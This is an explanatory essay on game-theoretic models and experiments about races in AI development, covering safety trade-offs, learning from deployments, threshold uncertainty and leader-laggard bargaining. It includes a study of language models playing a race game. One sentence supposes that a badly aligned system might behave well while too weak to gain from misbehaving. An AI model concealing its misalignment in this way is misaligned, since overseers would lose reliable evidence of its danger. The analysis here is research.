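When the prize is very distant, a small lead is worth almost nothing and teams care about their income each round. A copier then loses a little to an unsafe rival in the first round and earns as much as the rival afterwards. When it meets another copier, both stay safe. With Han and colleagues' example values (*b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5), their formulas give these thresholds:

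| Risk of a setback above which… | Near prize | Distant prize, no detection | Distant prize, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| all teams are better off safe | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| always-safe play beats always-unsafe play | 78% | 64% | any risk |
| copying beats always-unsafe play | 78% | 25% | 17% |

If nobody detects unsafe play, copying can succeed at much lower levels of risk than always playing safe can. When detection is frequent, always playing safe does better than copying, because a copier that turns unsafe also risks losing its income.

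Part of the copier's advantage comes from the payoff formula, which gives a team that copies an unsafe rival no risk of a setback, even though that team plays unsafe in every round but the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold without detection would be 50% instead of 25%. That is still lower than the 64% for always playing safe, so the copier would keep a smaller advantage.

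When the prize is near, a team has to threaten its rival's lead to discourage unsafe play. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies safe teams that give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If this punishment stops both teams completely, nobody wins the prize, and safe play spreads when the risk is above 33%, rather than only above 78%. Safe teams can also help other safe teams go faster. This usually reduces unsafe play less than punishment does, but it avoids suppressing unsafe play where it is beneficial in the model.

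Who competes with whom can matter too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed teams on networks where they raced only against their neighbours. Unsafe play hardly changed when every team had four neighbours, but it fell in almost all conditions when a few teams had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through a well-connected minority. This would help less at the frontier of AI if the leading companies all compete with one another.

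### Imitation in place of strategy

A few AI companies have little in common with the hundred teams in an evolutionary model, which keep meeting new rivals and copying the successful ones. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) acknowledges that decisions in such models differ greatly from the rational decisions of classical game theory. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices. According to *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022), imitation can also preserve a strategy that is worse than another whatever everyone else does, if the way players imitate gives an advantage to rare or common strategies.

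Most of the result for a near prize also holds without imitation, however. Suppose two rational teams must each choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe. Against a safe rival, playing unsafe has the higher expected payoff whenever the risk *p* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 67% when *s* is 1.5. Against an unsafe rival, it has the higher expected payoff at any risk below 100%. So when the risk is below 67%, rational teams play unsafe, as imitators do.

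Above 67%, there are two equilibria, one in which both teams are safe and one in which both are unsafe. Imitation favours the unsafe equilibrium up to 78% and the safe one beyond that. Safe play also becomes risk dominant at 78%, meaning that above this threshold it is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

The assumption of imitation matters most in this upper range. At a risk of 70%, two companies that trusted each other could both stay safe, while a population of imitators would drift towards unsafe play. The model's teams also learn from the results of many earlier AI races, which real companies can't do.

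### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a similar game. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe option that advanced them one step and an unsafe one that advanced them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

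The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on there was a 20% chance that each round was the last. This makes nine rounds on average, though the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

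Two players who always play safe can expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 50 + 18 = 68, but only if they avoid a setback. If *r* is the maximum risk, safety is better for both when

$$59>68(1-r),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad r>1-\frac{59}{68}\approx 13\%.$$

Participants nevertheless played unsafe more than half the time in all three groups:

| Maximum risk | Expected points, both always safe | Expected points, both always unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
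|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

Mutual safety is hard to sustain because a lead of half a step wins the entire prize. If a player plays unsafe only once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival, its chance of a setback is only 6.7%, even with a maximum risk of 60%, and it can expect about 103 points instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria among four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two copying strategies that differ only in their first move. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players in equilibrium are unsafe throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other. A copier that starts safe against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points on average without any risk, while matching the rival from the start would earn it only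 6.8.

Their evolutionary model predicts the same pattern as rational choice when players strongly prefer to copy successful strategies, but neither prediction matches what people did at 60% and 90%. The model comes close to the data only if players often switch at random and earnings have little influence. In the best fit, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 points more has a 62% chance of adopting it, compared with 50% when the two earn the same.

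### What drove unsafe choices

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they played unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members acted unsafely more often, but they may also have differed from the other groups in other ways. About 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in unsafe behaviour was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

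A rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player would play unsafe. If the rival had just played unsafe, the player's odds of doing so were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People also respond to each other's moves in ordinary repeated dilemmas, but here a player who matched a rival's unsafe move was still half a step behind. Players who played unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

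The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were one step further behind had about a third higher odds of playing unsafe, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to 57%. This result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, and describe the results as associations.

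Players who fell behind had a reason besides fear to play unsafe. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more points each round by playing unsafe, at no risk. In patent-race models, by contrast, a laggard often gives up to save the cost of research. In a real AI race, a laggard's accident could harm the laggard and everybody else, so the experiment leaves out a reason for laggards to be careful.

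### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the participants in the human experiment played the same game. The models were two Claude models from Anthropic, two small GPT models from OpenAI and three from Google's low-cost Gemini Flash lines.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended much less than people's did on what the rival had just done. The rival's last move best predicted unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in progress best predicted it for GPT-5-nano.

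The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano played mostly safe at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and did so 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average of 33% unsafe play suggests that it also played mostly safe at 60%, as two players would to maximize their joint payoff.

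Most of the language models played in fewer ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all of them among the human participants. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because about half of its games fitted none of the eleven.

Part of this contrast comes from how the comparison was set up. Sixty games played by one language model resemble sixty games played by one person more than games played by sixty people. The language models also raced against copies of themselves, while people faced rivals with different habits.

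It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers presented the same game with a different story.

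We can't infer from either experiment how much safety a company or a state would give up. The human participants were individuals who played for a few pounds and couldn't negotiate or harm anyone outside the game. The results are more useful as a warning against predicting behaviour from payoffs alone, since some players were mostly safe and others mostly unsafe under the same payoffs. They also give companies and governments reason to expect that a rival may respond to an unsafe move with one of its own, even when that is dangerous for the rival.

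The results for language models would matter more directly if companies let AI agents make decisions about development. In that case, the agents' instructions could matter more than the payoffs. Pham and colleagues told some language models about their company's executive, in descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

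## Learning about danger by waiting and by deploying

Players in the race experiments knew the chance of a setback before their first move, but AI developers don't. What developers learn during the race can change how much safety they give up. They can learn how to make the technology safer, for example by finding a better way to test systems, which makes each later deployment less dangerous. They can also learn how dangerous the technology already is. An alarming incident gives a developer a better estimate of a system's danger without changing the danger itself.

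### Waiting for a safer version

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. At level 1, a state can wait or deploy the only version it can build. At level 2, it can wait, deploy the strongest version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The strongest version has a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. At level 3, the technology carries no risk, so a state that reaches this level deploys and the race ends safely.

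If both states deploy in the same period, the stronger version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster, and the other gets a chance only if neither happens. A state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the states. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Delay does not reduce payoffs, and a state without a rival would wait for level 3. States hurry only because the rival might win or cause a disaster first.

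Whether a laggard hurries depends on enmity and on what it can already build. In one example that fits the paper's assumptions, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has a 1% chance per period of moving up. Each time the leader deploys its safer version, it has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard has only one version, which gives it a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys.

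At enmity 0.5 the laggard waits, and the race has about a 7% chance of ending in disaster. At enmity 0.9 the laggard deploys because the leader will probably win otherwise, even though the laggard is far more likely to cause a disaster than to win. The chance of disaster is then about 41%. If the laggard caught up, both states would use the safer version and the chance would fall back to 7%.

When enmity is high, a close race can therefore be safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, a close rival either makes the leader less careful or leaves its level of care unchanged. That model assumes that a team's capability doesn't affect how safely it can build. In this model, knowledge lets a state reach the same performance at less risk, so a laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble. The race is often safest of all when the laggard is too weak to have any real chance and gives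 up.

Stafford and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that other countries should help a laggard catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

### When a safety advance backfires

A safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level, and the safer version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The next table varies the risk of the strongest version a state can build. The laggard's only version has the same risk, because it too is at the limit of what its builder understands. The last column follows from the model's equations.

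| Risk of the strongest version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | safer version | 4% |
| 18% | safer version | waits | strongest version | 9% |
| 16% | strongest version | deploys | strongest version | 17% |

Research that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 22% to 16% would thus make a disaster about four times as likely. Even if researchers cut that risk almost to 5%, the overall chance of a disaster would be about 5%, still higher than at the start.

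At 22%, two tied states would both choose the safer version, so the leader can wait and let the laggard catch up. At 18%, tied states would use the strongest version, and the leader tries to win before that happens. At 16%, the laggard finds its own version safe enough to risk using. The leader then deploys its strongest version, partly to win before the laggard can cause a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. It does the most harm between rivals who would otherwise be cautious. At enmity 0.6, both states use their strongest versions whether the risk is 22% or 16%, so the same research lowers the overall chance of disaster from 24% to 17%. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safe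 so that states choose it instead.

These figures are for the safest equilibrium available, and rival states may not settle on it. States in the model also can't speed up safety research by paying for it, and they learn nothing from deploying. The 2022 draft is marked preliminary and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

### What quiet deployments reveal

States in that model know exactly how risky each version is. Real developers have to estimate the risk, and deployment gives them evidence. Bayes' rule describes how that evidence should change their estimate.

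Say that alignment is either hard, with a 20% chance of an incident in each deployment, or easy, with a 2% chance. A developer starts out thinking that both are equally likely. The rule multiplies the odds of "hard" against "easy" by how much more likely the evidence is if alignment is hard:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hard})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{easy})}.$$

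The probability that a deployment is quiet, meaning that it passes without an incident, is 80% if alignment is hard and 98% if it is easy. Each quiet deployment therefore multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by about 0.82. Five of them reduce the odds from 1 to 0.36, which lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 27%. An incident is ten times as likely if alignment is hard, so if the sixth deployment causes one, the odds rise to 3.6 and the probability to about 78%. The developer would then need about eleven more quiet deployments to return to 27%.

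The calculation depends on the danger appearing in small ways first. A badly aligned system might behave well while it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. If 2% of deployments cause an incident whether alignment is hard or easy, a quiet deployment leaves the odds unchanged. The developer will still put the chance of "hard" at 50% after a thousand quiet deployments.

A developer can't be sure which kind of danger it faces. If it thinks that half of the hard cases are silent in this way, five quiet deployments lower its probability of "hard" only to 41%. More quiet deployments can't lower it below a third, because they rule out only the dangers that give warnings.

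Developers also replace their systems. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next system is so different that developers can learn nothing about it from earlier ones. A developer whose estimated probability of danger had fallen to 27% should raise it back to 34% before deploying the new system. OpenAI expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and this works best when the systems differ little and their failures start small.

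### When one side's deployment informs both

A rival can often learn from a deployment without taking part in it. Economists study this with the two-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff it can discover only by trying. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the problem to several players who learn from each other's attempts. Information then benefits everyone, so each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to others. But a player may also experiment more today because of the encouragement effect, in which its results could lead others to experiment sooner and it learns from them in turn.

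Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved a simpler version, in which the risky option either produces occasional successes or never produces any. It could describe two developers testing a new safety method. Their established method is worth *s* = 1 a year to each. The new one, if it works, gives a developer a success worth 10 about once every five years, or *g* = 2 a year on average. If *N* developers decide together, they should stop testing when the probability that the method works falls to

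$$p^*_N=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s},$$

where *μ* is the discount rate divided by the rate of successes. At a discount rate of 10%, *μ* is 0.5. A single developer stops at 25%, and two that cooperate stop at 17%. But in the symmetric equilibrium, two that decide separately both stop at 25%, as if each were alone, and they test less than they jointly should before that.

This version has no encouragement effect, because the first success proves that the method works. A developer that has already succeeded can learn nothing more from its rival's tests. Developers can still do better by taking turns, and they learn faster the more evenly they share the burden of testing.

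The free-riding is partly a result of the solution method, which assumes that players respond only to current beliefs and not to who did the testing. This assumption, the Markov restriction, also rules out trigger strategies. Hörner et al. (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, drop it and find equilibria with the efficient amount of experimentation, provided that payoffs include some continuous random variation, as in Bolton and Harris's model. Developers who watch each other's safety work might therefore sustain a joint effort by withdrawing when a partner stops contributing.

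Evidence about danger usually arrives as bad news, and this changes the result. In *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015), players decide whether to use a technology that may fail. The paper's example is the lithium-ion battery. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

Take a conventional technology that costs 1 a year and a new one that costs nothing if it is good. If the new one is bad, it breaks down about once every five years, at a cost of 10 each time. With a discount rate of 10%, the formulas give the highest probability of "bad" at which a player will still use it:

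| Who decides | Uses the new technology up to a probability of "bad" of |
|---|---|
| One player that considers only current costs | 50% |
| One player that also values what it learns | 75% |
| Two players deciding separately | 79% |
| Two players deciding together | 83% |

Each player is more willing to use the technology when there is a second player. Use without incident is weak evidence that the technology is safe, which encourages the other player to use it and so produce more evidence. The players still free-ride, however. When the probability of "bad" is between 62.5% and 79%, each uses the new technology for only part of its work and relies on the other for the rest of the evidence. In that range, a little free information about the technology can leave both worse off, because it changes how the other player behaves.

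Keller and Rady treat the shortfall from 83% as too little experimentation because a breakdown in their model harms only the player that used the technology. An AI accident could harm everyone. Encouragement would then add to developers' recklessness, and free-riding would be useful because developers would hold back while they waited to see what happened to their rivals. But free-riding would do little to restrain developers in a race for a decisive prize, because a developer that waits for its rival's results might lose the race.

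### How fast to adopt while harms are uncertain

A government that could set the pace for everyone would still have to decide how long to wait for evidence. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster reveals this at some unknown time, and some sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that the technology is harmful.

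In their model, a sector should switch only when the gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, this condition is

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

*Q* is the sector's output with the new technology (*N*) or the old one (*O*), and *g* is its growth rate. *μ* is the probability that the technology is harmful, and *λ* is the hazard rate of a disaster if it is harmful. *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, *δ* is the damage relative to the sector's output, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

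For example, suppose the new technology starts out 20% more productive than an old one that doesn't improve, and has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the hazard rate is 10% a year, the damage is twice the output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. With a discount rate of 5%, a sector should wait about 16 years if the new technology improves by 3% a year and about 20 years if it improves by 4%.

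It can make sense to adopt a better technology later, because the damage it could do grows with its power, and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. However, faster improvement can speed up adoption in the early years, because it widens the productivity gap sooner. The sectors where the technology could do the least damage should adopt it first, and adoption typically speeds up as the danger looks less likely. Private firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may help.

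Their case for delay depends on the assumption that a disaster is as likely to reveal the harm when one sector uses the technology as when all of them do, so society learns just as fast by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real-world use. This generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react to them. The case is stronger if regulators can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

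Gans's argument is convincing for harms like these, which build up visibly and leave time to respond. It fails for a danger whose first clear sign would be a catastrophe, because more deployment would produce little evidence before the catastrophe happened.

### Knowing where the danger begins

Developers might know that a sufficiently capable system would be catastrophic but not know how capable it would have to be. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used 400 students in groups of ten to test how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They did not tell the participants that the experiment was about climate change.

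Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips for €0.10 each and ten expensive ones for €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each of the ten members received €0.05 for every chip contributed. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What players knew | Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution |
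|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only (loss between €10 and €20) | 150 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss only | between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and each of the others gives 15, a player who keeps five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. The player who buys it gains at most 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the usual 5 cents, but pays €1 for the chip, even though the group as a whole would gain €2.

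A known threshold thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which players have good reason to trust each other. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When the threshold was the only uncertainty, groups proposed higher targets, but 82% of players gave less than they had pledged.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself only if players can narrow the threshold to a range of less than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results that fit this well. No group avoided the loss when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, but 40% of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

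In these experiments, players contributed only once and learned nothing along the way. By contrast, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds. At first, players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before round six, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

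The less precise warning made no significant difference, but the more precise one raised contributions in the second half to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. Seven of these ten groups reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten groups that received no warning, though with so few groups this difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten reached $132 ($22 per player), the amount that guaranteed safety.

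For AI, this suggests that research on where the danger begins could do more to encourage restraint than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. But the research would have to be very precise, and nobody can currently estimate the dangerous level of capability to within 10%. Rival developers could also dispute any such estimate, whereas the players accepted the announced range as fact.

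### When evidence leads to restraint

The earlier two-developer table shows how the same learning process can first weaken restraint and then strengthen it. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 5 if alignment is easy but only 2 if it is hard, and the other payoffs stay the same. If *p* is the probability that alignment is hard, racing alone has an expected payoff of 5 − 3*p*, compared with 3 for mutual restraint.

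| Evidence so far | Probability of "hard" | Value of racing alone | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Five quiet deployments | 27% | 4.2 | 0.38 |
| Then an incident | 78% | 2.6 | none |

The last column uses the trigger strategy and leaves out what the developers will learn later. With a discount factor of 0.3, they can sustain restraint at first, but five deployments without an incident are enough to end it. After the incident, each developer prefers restraint if the other holds back, even in a single round. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

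Becoming less careful after deployments without incident is reasonable if alignment is easy, but a mistake if the danger gives no small warning signs. Developers can't tell from their own records which is the case.

Both developers also have to learn of the incident. If it happens at A and A keeps it secret, B still puts the chance of "hard" at 27% and prefers to race. A now believes the danger is much greater, but it also races because it expects B to.

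## Repeated bargaining between a leader and a laggard

A country or developer that is ahead could offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. Both may prefer this deal to racing, but the laggard will refuse if it expects the leader to break the deal once the leader is far enough ahead.

### Promises that a stronger side won't keep

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) used this kind of commitment problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

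Suppose a leader and a laggard share benefits worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Either side can start a contest, such as a war or an all-out race. The winner takes all the remaining benefits, but the contest destroys 10% of them. At present each side has a 50% chance of winning, so the contest is worth 4.5 to each. An even split would give each 5.

Next year, however, the leader's chance of winning will rise to 80%. The contest will then be worth 7.2 to the leader, so it won't accept less, and at most 2.8 will remain for the laggard. Even if the leader hands over everything this year, the laggard gets only 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 by waiting. That is less than it expects from a contest now, so it starts one. If the leader's chance were going to rise only to 60%, the laggard could get up to 5.14 by waiting, and a deal would be possible.

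Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such failures. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the leader and the laggard can expect from a contest now, *M*₁′ what the leader can expect from one next year, and *B* the total value to be shared. Bargaining fails if

$$\delta M_1'-M_1\ >\ B-(M_1+M_2).$$

The left side is how much power shifts in a year, and the right side is how much the two save by avoiding the contest. In the example, the shift is 1.98 and the saving is 1.

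In Fearon's account, a declining side can fight even when neither side is misinformed about the other, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to press too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise.

Repetition doesn't solve this problem if the victim of a betrayal can't retaliate. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

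Fearon also mentions that the rising side might avoid a preventive war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. For example, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the motive for such a war.

### A race in which the leader can share discoveries

Stafford and Trager apply a similar idea to technology. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research has a cost and a fixed chance of producing a discovery, and each state's discoveries accumulate. Any discovery that is new to both states may be "transformative AI", the milestone that ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every later period, and the loser takes a loss. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

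At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge. A discovery is worth twice as much to a state if the other state doesn't have it, so the leader loses something by sharing. But the laggard can use shared discoveries without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested them.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. After each new discovery, the leader gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. It doesn't have to share the milestone itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does research, both race from then on.

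One of the paper's examples shows when they would keep this deal. Research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of success, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the milestone. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that alone has it. Each state's research causes accidents that cost both states 0.25 per period on average. Winning is worth 1 per period, losing costs 4, and the discount factor is 0.95. The model's equations then give these values, with the leader's measured just after it has made a discovery:

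| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: keep the deal | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

The deal works only at a gap of two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stay out, and at a gap of three, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing.

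Higher stakes can make a deal possible because the leader has more to lose in a race. If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader withholds its discoveries at every gap. If the harm is 40, the deal works at gaps of five and six, where the laggard's chance of winning a race is only 8% or 6%. A laggard with more to lose must be further behind before it agrees to stay out of the race.

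The upper limit on the gap disappears when the average cost of accidents is high enough. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in the first example, the leader shares however far ahead it is, just to stop the laggard's dangerous research. If discoveries are worth little, a deal may be unnecessary, because a laggard that is far behind gives up by itself. If discoveries are worth too much, at least one side refuses to cooperate, whatever the gap.

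However, the deal slows only the laggard. In the example with a gap of two, it halves the number of accidents per period but delays the milestone only slightly, from about 23.5 periods on average in a race to 25.

### Why paying the laggard may not work

A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid this problem, but they let the gap grow. Suppose the laggard would give up without payment once it was five discoveries behind, so the leader would stop paying then. At a gap of four, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it may prefer to race while it still has a chance. If the leader expects that, it has less reason to pay at a gap of three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the leader may never start paying.

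Technology sharing prevents this by keeping the gap constant. The laggard can still threaten to resume racing, so the leader has the same reason to share in the tenth period as in the first. In terms of Powell's condition, sharing prevents the shift in power that payments allow during the deal.

Payments can work better than sharing when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect them to continue long enough to accept them. In some cases only payments work. Sharing works better when discoveries are frequent but the milestone is still far off. Stafford and Trager's abstract on the Centre for the Governance of AI website also includes this part of the argument. They marked the full draft of July 2022 as preliminary and do not seem to have released a later version.

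Sharing can't prevent the sudden shift in power when the leader reaches the milestone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. It could, for example, place assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke the promise. But the country might not care about losing them if powerful AI made it enormously richer. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that the advantage would be decisive, or expect to catch up eventually.

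Such a promise could also make the earlier bargain easier. In the first example, if the leader could credibly reduce the laggard's cost of losing from 4 to 1 while its own cost stayed at 4, the deal would also work at a gap of one.

### When one side can cheat in secret

The model so far assumes that each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager also let the laggard do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's discoveries. The laggard would reveal this research if it used its own discoveries extensively or had an accident. Secret research therefore brings little benefit unless the laggard reaches the milestone first, and it costs money and risks an accident. If the milestone is far away, or accidents are likely or very damaging, the laggard may do better by keeping the deal, even though the leader can't check whether it does.

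In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader then promises to share a discovery at regular intervals instead of after each success. This can also be an equilibrium, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses, much as weak demand sets off price wars in Green and Porter's model.

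These results show that a deal doesn't always need perfect monitoring. But in each version, only one side's conduct is hidden, and real rivals would have to worry about both kinds of cheating at once.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Some were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers needed their consent. In return, Article IV of the final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful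 uses of nuclear energy (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Technology sharing is not the only reason, since many countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such guarantees matter. They also discuss the historian Dane Swango's objection that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not commit the United States to help states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that the United States helped some states outside the treaty anyway. They reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading the states that gave up nuclear weapons.

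A more serious objection is that civilian help may spread the weapons it is supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. States that already want a bomb may be keener to get help, which could explain some of this. According to Stafford and Trager, the same research also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), a later article in the same journal, takes the opposite view in its title.

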